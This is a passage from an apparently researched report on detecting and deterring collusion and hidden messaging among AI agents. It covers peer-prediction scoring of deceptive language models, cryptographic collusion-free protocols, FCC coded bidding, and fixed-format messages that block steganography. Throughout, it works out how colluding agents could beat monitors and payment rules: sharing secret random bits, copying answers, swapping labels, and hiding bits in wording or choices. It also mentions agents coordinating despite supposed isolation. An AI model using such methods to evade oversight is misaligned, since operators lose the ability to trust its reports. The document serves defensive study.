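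In their example, the decision-maker initially thinks that a certain state is 45% likely. The experts see the result of a study that would change this to either 30% or 60%. Whichever result they see, they would rather the decision-maker acted on the other one, so the decision-maker couldn't believe a single expert. With two experts, the decision-maker responds to conflicting reports by choosing at random between two middling actions. Whichever result the experts saw, they like this less than the outcome of honest reports, so neither will lie alone, and the decision-maker learns the result of the study.

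Atakan and colleagues prove that such a punishment always exists for the study the experts would most like to run. They also note that the comparison is useless if the experts' information is unrelated, because honest reports would then differ too.

Comparing reports can expose a liar even when nobody can check the facts, but the guarantee holds only if one expert lies alone. If both experts report 60% after a result of 30%, their reports match and both get the action they prefer (this report's inference, not the paper's). The threat of punishment can then keep both experts lying, because one who told the truth alone would trigger it. Once the decision-maker expects this, it learns nothing from matching reports.

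### Opposed interests

The receiver is therefore protected when a shared lie would hurt at least one of the agents who have to tell it. Ten agents that all want more processor time protect against collusion no better than two, and adding one that wants less could help more than adding another ten of the same kind. *Collusion and Delegated Expertise* reaches a related conclusion about a principal who needs two pieces of information about a project. Two experts with one piece each serve the principal better than one expert with both, unless the experts can collude with each other and with the principal, in which case the single expert is better.

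The receiver also has to give weight to the report of an agent who would lose from the others' collusion. Suppose three agents have biases of equal length that point 120° apart. No shift in the receiver's decision benefits all three, but any two can gain at the expense of the third. If the receiver follows the majority, those two can outvote the only agent with a reason to object.

*Efficient Communication in Organizations* (Vaccari, 2022) makes a stronger case for opposed senders when senders lose something by lying, and lose more for larger lies. The receiver chooses between two actions. The paper compares simple arrangements that differ in whether the senders lean the same way and whether they report privately or publicly. Only one arrangement both avoids wasteful lying and is safe against collusion by senders who can talk to each other but can't make binding agreements. In that arrangement,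 two opposed senders report publicly, one after the other.

In a hypothetical example, a receiver should approve a project if its value is at least zero. The advocate gains 2 if the receiver approves it, and the critic gains 2 if the receiver rejects it. Lying reduces either agent's payoff by the difference between the value it claims and the true value. If the advocate claims a value of 1, the receiver will reject the project only if the critic claims less than −1.

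- If the value really is 1, the critic would have to pay more than 2 to gain 2, so it tells the truth.
- If the value is −0.5, the critic can claim just under −1 at a cost of about 0.5 and win. The advocate would have paid 1.5 for nothing, so it doesn't lie in the first place.

The first speaker's claim sets the standard of proof for the second. Vaccari notes that no arrangement achieves this result with pure cheap talk, where lying carries no penalty, so the operator still needs some penalty for lying, even with well-chosen opponents.

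Even when full revelation is impossible, collusion need not destroy all information. *Monotonic Cheap Talk* (Lu, 2018) studies several senders reporting a single number and finds partly informative equilibria that can resist collusion. In these equilibria, the senders who most want a high action are informative when the receiver wants a low one, and those who most want a low action are informative when the receiver wants a high one.

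### Copies of one model

Operators often run many copies of one model because this is cheaper than finding agents with different origins. Copies can still have opposed interests if they are trained on separate rewards. Miceli-Barone and colleagues trained buyers and sellers for bargaining profit, and the two learned to move prices against each other, though both started from Qwen3-8B. Instructions alone are a less reliable way to create opposed interests. In the benchmark by Hasani Balyani and colleagues, models sent almost the same messages whether the prompt stressed honesty or their own payoff, so telling one copy to advocate and another to criticize may not give them different aims.

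Agents opposed on one subject are also not necessarily opposed on others. Two copies that bargain hard over a price may both want to pass an evaluation or hide a mistake, and on those subjects they are biased in the same direction. The agents on the July message board worked together despite their supposed isolation. An operator who has one copy check another should therefore ask whether the checker would lose anything from the particular lie it is supposed to catch.

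Copies may even be able to collude without enforcement. Suppose the processor agent and the memory agent are copies, and each treats its own choice as evidence of what the other will choose. If each thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to match its choice, it expects to lose less by exaggerating than by being honest, even if they never meet again (calculated here from the table of favors). Nobody has shown that current models reason this way about their reports, but Battaglini's proof that talk alone can't sustain the agreement assumes that agents don't.

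Models trained by rival companies are less likely to share aims and private conventions, but the operator still has to arrange for one model to lose when another lies. Rewarding agents whenever their reports agree doesn't do this by itself, because two agents that tell the same lie also agree.

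## Paying agents for reports that predict each other

Peer prediction is a more careful scheme than rewarding agreement alone when nobody can check the answers. The operator pays each agent according to how well its report helps predict another agent's report. Because what one agent saw is evidence of what the other saw, the operator can set the payments so that honesty earns more than lying.

*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2009) gives the example of Alice, who hires a plumber she considers 80% likely to be good. Good plumbers satisfy 90% of their customers and bad ones 15%. A review site pays Alice $1.54 if she and another customer both leave positive reviews, $2.62 if both leave negative reviews, and nothing if their reviews differ.

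| What Alice saw | Chance that the other customer was satisfied | Expected pay for a positive review | Expected pay for a negative review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | 87% | $1.34 | $0.34 |
| Bad work | 39% | $0.60 | $1.60 |

If the other customer is honest, Alice earns a dollar more by being honest too. But if both always write negative reviews, each gets $2.62, while honest customers average $1.40 (calculated here).

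*An Information Theoretic Framework For Designing Information Elicitation Mechanisms That Reward Truth-telling* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proposes paying each agent the mutual information between its report and a peer's. An agent that always gives the same answer earns nothing, because a constant report has no mutual information with any other report. An agent also cannot raise its payment by altering what it saw before reporting it, because doing so cannot increase the mutual information.

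### A weak model as the expert

*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate and train language models. Several models, the participants, answer the same question. In each round, one participant is the source, whose answer is scored, and another is the target. A separate model, the expert, tries to predict the target's answer. The expert can be much weaker than the participants.

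1. The expert reads the question and gives a probability for the answer that the target actually wrote.
2. It does this again after reading the source's answer as well.
3. The source's score is the change in the logarithm of that probability:

score = log Pr(target's answer | source's answer) − log Pr(target's answer)

If the source's answer raises the probability from 10% to 40%, for example, the source scores log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If it lowers the probability to 5%, the source scores −1 bit. Each participant acts as the source with every other participant as the target, and its final score is its average score as a source. Participants score nothing as targets, but they don't know their role when they write, so they have no reason to be less informative as targets.

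Qiu and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium gives any agent a higher expected payoff. A participant is honest here if it reports the answer it privately arrived at, even if that answer is wrong. The theorem assumes that all participants and experts share the same beliefs about how the participants' answers are related. In a second theorem, beliefs can differ but must come from one common distribution, and honesty is still approximately an equilibrium when there are enough participants and experts.

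The proof also assumes that each report depends only on the participant's own private answer. If the experts state their true probabilities, an honest source's expected score is the mutual information between its answer and the target's. For any function *f*, the data processing inequality gives

I(*f*(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y)

so a participant that transforms its answer before reporting it can't raise the mutual information.

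### Results with language models

In the training experiment, four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of them instructed to deceive, answered questions on 85 subjects. The only expert was SmolLM-135M, a model about a sixtieth of their size. The researchers had fine-tuned an 8B model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score. It regained most of its lost accuracy, although this training used no correct answers. It recovered less when a model judge graded the answers directly, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters.

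Qiu and colleagues also tested whether scores could separate honest from deceptive participants. Model judges did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times their size, while peer prediction still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert. They explain that an expert that can solve a question itself gains little from the source's answer. A weak expert must rely on it, so its prediction improves a lot if the source is honest and gets worse if the source is deceptive.

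The same effect makes strong experts a poor choice. In a further test with participants of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, the researchers measured how well each method's scores correlated with whether an answer was correct. Correlations with a yes-or-no outcome tend to be low, so the difference between the two columns matters more than the size of the numbers.

| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Model judge |
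|---|---|---|
| 0.135B | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

An operator with a trustworthy judge as capable as the participants should therefore probably use the judge. How well peer-prediction scores tracked accuracy also depended on the subject. The correlation across topics was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores went with lower accuracy. The participants in the deception tests had at most 27 billion parameters, so the tests are weak evidence about the strongest models of 2026.

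Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only participants who deceive alone, and they leave collusion to further research. In an appendix, they varied how many of four Llama participants they instructed to deceive. With Mistral-7B as the expert, a single deceiver scored lower than the honest participants, but two or three deceivers scored higher. With the smaller SmolLM-360M, honest participants outscored one or two deceivers, but the results against three were mixed.

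These deceivers shared a model and a prompt but had no way to agree on a particular falsehood, whereas agents with a hidden channel could agree on one.

### Noise that earns more than the truth

Suppose two agents each glance at a fair coin. Each sees the correct side 80% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. (The example and its figures are calculated here.) Honest reports match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. An expert that knows this gives the source log₂(0.68/0.5) = 0.444 bits when the reports match and log₂(0.32/0.5) = −0.644 bits when they don't. The average is

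0.68 × 0.444 − 0.32 × 0.644 ≈ 0.096 bits

If the agents secretly share a random bit and both report it instead of what they saw, their reports always match. Once the expert has learned this, each agent earns log₂(1/0.5) = 1 bit per round, about ten times what it earns by reporting truthfully. Even if the expert never learns and keeps expecting a match 68% of the time, each agent earns 0.444 bits per round.

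Two agents violate the assumption that each report depends only on the agent's own private answer when they base their reports on randomness that they share and the operator can't see. An agent that reported its own private coin toss would earn nothing, because no other agent's report would be related to the toss. The data processing inequality limits what agents can earn from what they observed, but not what they can earn from shared randomness. Longer answers leave room for more shared bits, and the answers in the experiments were typically 300 to 1,000 words long.

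The agents don't need to enforce this arrangement, because an agent whose partner reports the shared bit earns 1 bit by doing the same and nothing by telling the truth. By contrast, when Battaglini's processor and memory agents agreed to exaggerate for each other, each gained by breaking the agreement.

Enough honest agents can make shared noise unprofitable. An honest agent earns 0.096 bits from each of the others, while two agents who report a shared random bit earn 1 bit from each other and nothing from anyone else. With an expert that learns how each pair's reports are related, those two agents gain from sharing noise only if the pool has 11 or fewer members.

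But a pair with a hidden channel can earn more than it would by reporting noise. One agent can tell the other what it saw, and both can report that. They still earn 1 bit from each other, and because their reports are still right 80% of the time, they earn as much as honest agents do from everyone else. Copying therefore earns more than honest reporting in a pool of any size. Each report looks fine on its own, but an operator who thought the reports were independent would expect a matching pair to be right 94% of the time, when it is right only 80% of the time.

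### What payment rules can't prevent

Agents can also mislead the operator with a simple code. If everyone in the coin example reports heads as tails and tails as heads, the mutual information stays at 0.096 bits. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (Kong and Schoenebeck, 2016) proves that no payment rule can always pay more for honesty than for this kind of relabeling unless it uses some knowledge of how likely each answer is.

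Imagine that most plumbers are good in town A and most are bad in town B, its mirror image. Honest customers in town A send the same reports as customers in town B who swap "good" and "bad", and honest customers in town B send the same reports as customers in town A who swap them. A payment rule based only on reports must therefore pay the same for honesty in one town as for swapping in the other. So if honesty earned more than swapping in town A, swapping would earn more than honesty in town B.

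Kong and Schoenebeck designed a payment rule under which agents earn exactly as much by relabeling their answers as by reporting honestly, and less in every other equilibrium where they all use the same strategy. They consider relabeling unnatural and risky because it takes so much coordination. This argument is weaker when agents have a hidden channel, which can make coordination easier. But an operator who could check even a few answers would probably notice that the labels had been swapped.

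#### Coalitions of everyone

Jurca and Faltings point out that no payment rule can deter collusion among all the agents if they can pay one another. Under any rule, some set of reports earns the group the most money. The agents can send those reports regardless of what they saw, and compensate anyone who would otherwise leave the coalition.

Even without side payments, no payment rule can make honesty strictly better for agents who talk after seeing the facts. Suppose Alice already knows what every other customer will write. Her pay then depends only on her own review, so either one review pays more whatever she saw, or both pay the same. The rule therefore can't make her strictly prefer a positive review after good work and a negative one after bad work. Agents with a hidden channel can talk like this in the middle of a task.

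Collusion is easier to deter if at least one honest agent stays outside the coalition and the colluders don't know its report. Jurca and Faltings prove that payments can then deter a coalition of everyone else, even one with side payments, as long as the operator knows the relevant probabilities. Their rule in effect treats the coalition as a single forecaster, and the number of positive reports it sends as its forecast of the outside report. The coalition earns most on average when that forecast matches its real belief. The rule can be very expensive, and in their simulations the cost rose exponentially once the coalition included more than half of the agents.

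A stricter goal is to make honesty each colluder's best choice, whatever the other colluders report. No rule can do this if more than half of the agents collude. In simulations without side payments among colluders, protecting against collusion by less than a third of the agents added almost nothing to the cost.

#### Coalitions of limited size

*Strong Equilibria in Bayesian Games with Bounded Group Size* (Han, Tao and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many colluders it takes to make lying profitable. In its example, 100 agents each see a high or low signal, and high signals are twice as common as low ones. The operator pays each agent according to how well its report predicts the others' reports. An honest agent earns 0.627 on average. If 40 agents agree beforehand to always report "high", each earns 0.682.

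By their formula, a group needs at least 28 members for this to be profitable. If members refuse any plan that would lower their expected pay after either signal, the group needs at least 45. Switching to a logarithmic scoring rule raises the first minimum only from 28 to 29.

These thresholds assume that colluders can agree on a plan only before they see their signals. With a hidden channel that works during the task, just two agents can gain by colluding. If both report the first agent's signal, each earns 0.84 from the other instead of 0.627, and the same as before from the remaining 98 agents (calculated here). Han and colleagues also note that honesty can break down even for small groups once members share their signals.

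### Checking some answers against the truth

An operator may be able to pay to find out the truth for a few questions. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, consider this option for students who grade one another's essays. Judging an essay takes work, but anyone can see its length or spot its grammar mistakes. If students all grade by such features, they may agree more often with less work. Gao and colleagues prove that, for any rule that relies only on reports and works without known probabilities, there are cases where every student prefers grading this way to grading honestly. A secret shared bit is an extreme case of such a signal, since it takes no effort to read, is identical for both agents and has no connection to the truth.

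They then suppose that a teacher checks some of the grades and rewards students for accuracy on those. For the rest, the teacher can either use peer prediction or give everyone a flat reward. Under mild conditions, the flat reward needed no more checks than any general-purpose peer-prediction rule that Gao and colleagues knew of, and it gave a stronger guarantee. Peer prediction rewards agents for coordinating, so the checks have to outweigh that reward.

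In the coin example, suppose the operator checks 10% of answers and pays *F* for each checked answer that is correct. Honest agents are right 80% of the time, and agents who report the shared bit are right 50% of the time. The checks therefore pay honest agents 0.1 × 0.3*F* = 0.03*F* more per answer on average (calculated here).

- With flat pay for the other answers, any positive *F* is enough if looking at the coin costs nothing.
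- With one unit of pay per bit for the other answers, agents who report noise gain an extra 0.9 × (1 − 0.096) = 0.81, so *F* has to be above 27.

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Spot Check Equivalence*, dispute the claim that peer prediction generally makes things worse. They trace that result to three assumptions: that an agent's total pay is the sum of its pay for each task, that the payment for checked answers is fixed, and that agents who make no effort all see the same signal. When they simulated tournaments that pay agents by rank, some peer-prediction rules motivated effort about as well as checking half of the answers. But the simulated agents always reported what they saw, so these results don't cover collusion.

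Xu and colleagues also concede that cheap signals remain a strong objection. For example, people who label a language model's answers can judge more easily whether an answer sounds authoritative than whether it is true. Xu and colleagues describe a scheme by Kong and Schoenebeck that also pays careful agents for correctly predicting the cheap signal. The scheme assumes that careful agents can see that signal, but an honest agent can't see it if other agents keep it secret.

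Checks don't detect copying, because a copied answer is as likely to be right as the original. But if unchecked answers all earn the same pay, a matching report earns nothing extra, so the only reason to copy is to save effort.

### Drawing partners from separate groups

The operator can also choose whose report each agent must predict. If it pairs agents at random, colluders who report a shared bit earn something only when they are paired with each other. In the coin example, reporting noise earns more than reporting honestly only if more than 9.6% of an agent's possible partners are accomplices. Copying gains something if any partners are accomplices, but at 1% the gain is only 0.009 bits (both figures calculated here). A small drawback or risk in using the hidden channel could then be enough to deter it.

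Drawing partners from a group that contains no accomplices would be better still, but then the operator has to guess which agents could share a secret. Copies of one model are a poor choice. *More than Independent* (2026) reports that copies can collude without agreeing on a channel, and that groups of different models collude less. Mixing models doesn't seem to undermine peer prediction. Qiu and colleagues tested honest and deceptive versions of Llama, Mistral and Gemma models together, and weaker experts again did better at telling the honest versions from the deceptive ones.

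### Tasks that colluders can't match up

If a payment rule compares reports across several tasks, two agents who report shared bits also need to know which bit goes with which task. Gao and colleagues describe one such rule, by Shnayder and others, that pays 1 when two agents agree on the same task, then subtracts how often their answers to different tasks would agree. The next table applies this rule to many tosses of the coin, with values calculated for this report.

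| What the two agents do | Agreement on the same toss | Agreement across different tosses | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always say "heads" | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Report honestly | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Report shared bits in matching order | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |
| Report shared bits in unrelated orders | 50% | 50% | 0 |

If the operator gives each agent the tasks in a different order, and the agents can't tell which ones they have in common, agents that report shared noise earn nothing and honest agents earn 0.18. But an agent has to understand a task to answer it, and may then know enough to recognize it. An operator can reword a question or change the names in it, but two agents that each work out its meaning could still use that meaning to coordinate.

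This remedy is probably most useful for large batches of similar tasks, such as labeling images, and least useful for a single unusual question. It also fails if the agents can compare tasks while they work. Han and colleagues suggest giving human workers only 30 seconds to answer so they can't confer, but AI agents could exchange a lot in that time.

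## Message formats that leave nothing to choose

A sender can hide a message only where it has a choice. If the rules accept just one wording for each thing the sender may say, the wording cannot carry a second meaning. Lepinski and colleagues used this idea in 2005 to design protocols that prevent undetectable hidden messages.

The protocol is meant for games such as poker, played over a network without a trusted dealer. The players' computers have to shuffle and deal by exchanging encrypted messages, and secure encryption needs random numbers. But randomness also makes hidden messages undetectable, so two cheats could tell each other their hands while appearing to follow the rules. The protocol therefore uses randomness only when the players have nothing to tell each other.

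1. Before the deal, the players jointly generate all the keys and random numbers they will need. Cheats can hide messages at this stage, but nobody has seen a card yet, so they can say only what they could have told each other the day before.
2. During play, a player's move and the numbers fixed earlier together determine the message. For each bet or fold, the others will accept exactly one message. They can't predict it, but they can check it when it arrives, and they stop the game if they get anything else.

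To pass the check, a player attaches a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the player computed the message correctly from the numbers fixed before the deal without revealing anything else. Ordinary zero-knowledge proofs use fresh random numbers, which would again give cheats something to choose, so the protocol uses a variant in which each statement has only one acceptable proof.

Such a proof protects a player's secrets only if nobody else knows her key. If she gave the key to a partner before the game, the partner could read her secrets from her public proofs. Players therefore can't choose their own keys. They can't generate them through public messages alone either, because two cheats could share their decryption keys in advance, and each could then read everything addressed to the other.

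Sealed envelopes solve this problem. At the end of the preparation, each player puts unpredictable data in an envelope for every other player. All the envelopes go on the table before anyone opens one, so nobody can pass on what she has just read. Each player's key depends on everything she receives. As long as one player is honest, some of that data will be unpredictable to both cheats, and by the time one of them reads it, she has no private way to tell her partner.

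### What the moves themselves can carry

Lepinski and colleagues compare their protocol with a game run by a trusted dealer, in which each player sits in a sealed room and can communicate only with the dealer. Even there, cheats can agree on a strategy beforehand, compare notes afterward and learn something from each other's moves. A protocol is collusion-free if it gives them no further help. Four theorems say when this is possible:

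- Every finite game with public moves has a collusion-free protocol that uses envelopes and public broadcasts, given a standard cryptographic assumption.
- Some of these games have no such protocol if the players can only broadcast.
- Some games of unlimited length have none, even with envelopes.
- Some finite games with private moves have none, even with envelopes.

The three negative results rely on versions of a guessing game. A dealer shows player 1 three cards, each equally likely to be red or black. Player 1 publicly guesses the color of the first card, then player 2 guesses the second and player 3 the third. Suppose players 1 and 2 are cheats in sealed rooms. If player 1 always guesses correctly, player 2 learns nothing about the second card and is right half the time. Player 1 could instead name the second card's color, so that player 2 is always right, but player 1 would then be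 right only half the time. Either way, they average 1.5 correct guesses between them (calculated here).

If the players can only broadcast, cheats who share all their secrets in advance also see the same messages. Player 2 therefore knows everything player 1 knows, and both guess correctly every time.

Envelopes prevent this in a single game. But if the game can repeat without limit, player 1's guesses can gradually reveal what was in the envelopes. In a finite game, the designer can make the keys so long that the moves leak too few bits to be useful. Many tasks for AI agents have no fixed length, so this protection may not work for them.

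In draw poker, a player chooses which of five cards to replace. This allows 2⁵ = 32 different discards, so a discard can carry up to log₂ 32 = 5 bits, more than the 3.7 bits needed to name a card's rank (calculated here). The protocol doesn't remove this information, because the rules of poker let everyone see which cards a player replaces. But a player who chooses discards to send hidden messages will often end up with a worse hand.

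Keeping moves private can make collusion harder to prevent. In Poker′, a variant that Lepinski and colleagues also consider, the others learn only how many cards a player replaces. This variant has no collusion-free protocol, although ordinary poker does. The number of cards can carry at most log₂ 6 ≈ 2.6 bits, but without a dealer, a player's messages must somehow depend on which cards she discards. Her choice therefore affects messages that a partner can see, and she can use it to convey more than the number alone would.

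The theorems also cover only the messages the protocol defines, so cheaters can still signal through the timing of their messages, or by winking or coughing.

### Replacing the envelopes

Envelopes are hard to use over the internet. *Collusion-Free Protocols in the Mediated Model* (Alwen, shelat and Visconti, 2008) points out that even in person, the organizers would have to prevent marks on the envelopes and control their temperature. The paper takes the opposite approach by sending every message through a mediator, which adds so much randomness that no hidden signal survives but keeps the official content the same.

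A participant can still send a signal by choosing when to quit. In a protocol with 1,000 rounds, the choice of round can carry about 10 bits (calculated here). *Collusion-Free Multiparty Computation in the Mediated Model* (Alwen, Katz and colleagues, 2009) reduced this to a single bit and extended the method from a few two-party tasks to any joint computation. If a participant quits, the mediator sends dummy messages in their place, so the others learn only at the end that someone quit.

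They compare the mediator to the auctioneer in an auction that an Israeli health fund held for insurance companies. The bidders were searched for phones and sat in separate rooms. The auctioneer walked from room to room to collect bids and announce results, a job that a server could also do.

*Steganography-Free Zero-Knowledge* (Abdolmaleki, Fleischhacker and colleagues, 2022) describes a protocol in which an observer only has to read the messages, not change them. Each party first publishes a message that fixes the random numbers it will use later. After that, the parties can't feasibly produce two different conversations that the observer would accept. One intended use is protecting a server that malware infects after this preparation. The malware can't leak secrets through the server's proofs without alerting the observer.

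Ciampi, Lu and Zikas (2020), in *Collusion-Preserving Computation without a Mediator*, use trusted hardware tokens and an authenticated broadcast channel instead. Each method still requires trust in someone:

| Method | Whom one must trust | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Envelopes | At least one player, and whoever keeps the players from signaling in other ways | Requires physical exchange |
| Mediator | The mediator | A dishonest mediator lets cheats collude, though privacy and correctness survive if the keys were set up properly |
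| Observer | At least one of the two parties during the preparation | No protection if both cheat during the preparation |
| Hardware tokens | Whoever makes the tokens | No protection against collusion if a participant quits, though ordinary security remains |

A mediator seems the easiest of these to provide, because an operator of AI agents often carries their messages anyway. But Alwen and colleagues' mediator works because a cryptographic message has an exact official content and everything else in it is random. A sentence has no such clear division. A program that paraphrases an agent's message can change the words, but if it keeps the meaning, it also keeps the agent's choice of which facts to mention.

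### Coded bids in spectrum auctions

A fixed menu is a simpler way to limit choice. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted one after bidders apparently used the last digits of their bids to divide up radio licenses. Cramton and Schwartz (1999), in *Collusive Bidding in the FCC Spectrum Auctions*, studied an auction that ran from August 1996 to January 1997 and offered 1,479 licenses in 493 numbered markets. Bidders could bid any whole-dollar amount above a minimum, so they could use the last three digits to identify a market. This changed a bid by less than $1,000, and many bids were in the hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars.

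For example, the phone companies USWest and McLeod both wanted a license for Rochester, Minnesota, which was market 378. In round 59, USWest bid $313,378 for Waterloo, Iowa, where McLeod held the highest bid. McLeod had to pay $58,000 more than its earlier bid to get Waterloo back. When McLeod kept bidding on Rochester, USWest bid $62,378 for Marshalltown, another of McLeod's markets, and then won Rochester. USWest was apparently using the last three digits of its bids to tell McLeod to leave market 378 alone.

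This code wasn't strictly hidden, since the FCC and the Department of Justice noticed it. Cramton and Schwartz stress that their evidence is circumstantial. They found that six of the 153 bidders regularly used coded or retaliatory bids, and that those six won about 40% of the spectrum, measured by the population it covered. On the two groups of licenses open to all bidders, the six paid about $2.50 per person covered, compared with $4.34 for everyone else. After adjusting for differences between markets and for Sprint, which paid unusually high prices, the figures were $3.06 and $4.41.

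Prices were not noticeably lower on the licenses that bidders won after a successful signal. Cramton and Schwartz think this understates the damage, because bidders signaled where competition was already strong, and the threat of retaliation may have kept prices down elsewhere.

The FCC responded with "click-box" bidding, in which bidders choose how many fixed increments to add and the software calculates the amount. This removes the spare digits but not the choice of which license to bid on, and that choice can be a threat by itself. Cramton and Schwartz identified 23 episodes with coded digits, of which 12 succeeded, and 14 episodes of retaliation without coded digits, of which 7 succeeded. The samples are small, and their method probably missed some of the uncoded cases, but threats seem to have worked about as well without the digits.

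As in poker, bidders could still signal through their moves under a fixed format. The FCC also experimented with anonymous bidding. According to *Auction Design and Tacit Collusion in FCC Spectrum Auctions*, this should in theory make tacit collusion harder, because a threat is less useful when its target can't easily tell who sent it. Cramton and Schwartz recommend more competition, since the signaling bidders paid about the same as others on the most competitive licenses.

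### What a menu costs

Text written by a language model offers far more choice than three digits. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) estimates that such text can hide several bits of information per token (a word or part of a word). At 3 bits per token, a 200-token message could in principle hide up to 600 bits, but this limit doesn't show how much current models can hide.

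To see what an operator would gain and lose by imposing a menu, return to the agent that reports what share of a budget a computing job needs. Suppose the form divides the scale into N equal steps, and the agent honestly picks the right one. The receiver then allots the middle of that step, and its loss is

1/(12N²)

An agent that ignores the truth and picks steps for their hidden meaning can convey up to log₂ N bits. The next table, calculated for this report, compares the two.

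| Format | Receiver's loss if the agent is honest | Most the message can hide (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Free text, 200 tokens | about 0 | 600 |
| 100 steps | 0.000008 | 6.6 |
| 10 steps | 0.0008 | 3.3 |
| 4 steps | 0.0052 | 2 |
| 2 steps | 0.0208 | 1 |
| No message | 0.0833 | 0 |

Replacing free text with a whole percentage removes about 99% of the room for hidden signals and barely increases the receiver's loss, because most of that room came from the many ways to word the same fact. After that, each bit the operator removes halves the number of values the message can take and quadruples the receiver's loss. Removing the last few bits therefore increases the loss sharply, and removing all of them leaves no message.

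The menu can lose even less information if the agent would have been vague anyway. At the earlier bias of 0.12, a form with two boxes, for needs below and above 0.26, supports the same equilibrium as free text and can hide at most 1 bit. But an operator who gave this form to the language models that Hasani Balyani and colleagues tested would lose information that those models currently reveal.

A menu also makes it harder to hide a message without lying. In free text, an agent can state the true figure and hide something else in the wording, but on a form with one true answer, an agent that chooses its answer to send a hidden message will usually have to choose a false one. A penalty for false claims then deters hidden messages too. If the operator can check every claim, even a very detailed form leaves the agent no choice, so the operator doesn't have to make the form less detailed.

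But the table is adequate only if the one thing worth reporting is a number that the designer thought to ask for. If a job needs an unusual chip, or the whole task is a mistake, the form may have no field for saying so. A free-text field would let the agent explain, but it would also restore most of the room for hidden signals. One compromise would be to send free-text remarks only to a human and not to the other agents, which works only if such remarks are rare.

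### Structured messages between AI agents

Researchers have begun to restrict what AI agents can send one another, though mostly for reasons other than hidden signaling. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (Jacob, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2025) presents a defense against prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in text that an agent will read. The defense splits the agent into a part that reads untrusted text but can't act and a part that acts but receives only whole numbers, decimals, yes-or-no values and choices from a fixed list.

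They built a shopping agent, a calendar agent and a bug-fixing agent. Injected instructions never succeeded against any of the three, and the agents remained useful. The bug-fixing agent, for instance, can learn a bug's file, line and type without seeing the bug report.

The shopping agent turns each product review into two scores from 0 to 10. This design was not meant to stop collusion. A number can't contain a written instruction to a language model, but a partner who knows a code can still read a message in it. The two scores allow 121 combinations, or 6.9 bits per review (calculated here). A number without a fixed range or precision could hide far more, so an operator worried about collusion would need to limit both.

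Stricter designs give the part that acts no information from the untrusted text. *Twin Agent* (2026) argues that an agent that must plan everything before it sees any information from that text will struggle with long tasks such as software engineering, where agents keep checking results and changing their approach.

Tailor (2026), in *Verifier-Bound Communication for LLM Agents*, directly tested message restrictions as a defense against collusion. A small program called the verifier checks each message before anyone else can use it. It requires a fixed set of fields in a fixed order, with one permitted name for each thing, and rejects everything else. To measure hidden information, Tailor trained programs to guess a secret from the messages and counted how much more often they succeeded than the best guess made without seeing the messages. The next table compares simpler defenses that don't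 use the full verifier.

| What happens to the messages | Usefulness score | Exact task success | Decoder's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields | 0.900 | 83% | 0 |
| Overseer that can block messages | 0.806 | 69% | 0 |
| Cleaning | 0.800 | 75% | 18 points |
| Paraphrasing | 0.704 | 60% | 24 points |
| Nothing, or checking afterward | 0.705 | 63% | 32 points |

Paraphrasing, the closest equivalent to a mediator that re-randomizes, removed only about a quarter of the decoder's advantage. Fixed fields removed all of it, and the agents also did better at their tasks. The usefulness score includes credit for correct formatting, which favors fixed fields, but exact task success rose as well. The agents ran on open models such as Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. Models of this size may benefit from a form that specifies what to write, so the gain may not carry over to stronger models. An advantage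 of zero shows only that these particular decoders failed.

Results varied a lot between kinds of task:

| Task | Decoder's advantage | Exact task success |
|---|---|---|
| Summarizing | 2 points | 92% |
| Joint decisions | 4 points | 98% |
| Using tools | 13 points | 60% |
| Planning | 35 points | 67% |
| Negotiating | 35 points | 84% |

The likely reason is that planning and negotiation leave more than one acceptable answer. Tailor proves that if colluding agents can choose freely among M valid options, each message can carry at least log₂ M hidden bits, however strict the format. With eight acceptable plans, that is 3 bits per message, or 60 bits over 20 messages (calculated here).

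Tailor's remedy uses a public random number to pick among equally valid options. This removes the agent's choice, as the poker protocol does, but the verifier has to know which options are equally valid. In a negotiation or an open-ended plan, working that out may take most of the effort.

In the full version, each message also includes a cryptographic proof that the agent followed the procedure. When Tailor trained simulated colluders to look for gaps, their decoders gained at most 5 points. The proofs took a median of 27.5 seconds per turn, which is acceptable for an overnight job but not for a conversation. Proving only about one turn in six cut the median delay on the other turns to less than a millisecond, but left those turns without a proof.

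Another approach keeps ordinary language but fixes in advance the random numbers a model uses to pick its words, so that a trusted computer can repeat the calculation and check almost every word. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, apply this to an attacker who has taken over a server and hides a stolen model in its replies to users. Small differences between computers still leave the attacker a little freedom in choosing words. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the check reduced the information an attacker could smuggle out to less than 0.5% of what would otherwise be possible, so a theft that would have taken about a day would take more than 200 days.

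The check compares a reply with what the model would have written. This catches a tampered server but not a model that itself hides messages, because the trusted computer, running the same model on the same input, will produce the same hidden message.

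## Finding hidden information by comparing listeners

Planning and negotiation usually require agents to write freely. An operator who allows this has to look for hidden messages, either by studying the text or by watching who benefits from it.

### What the messages alone can't settle

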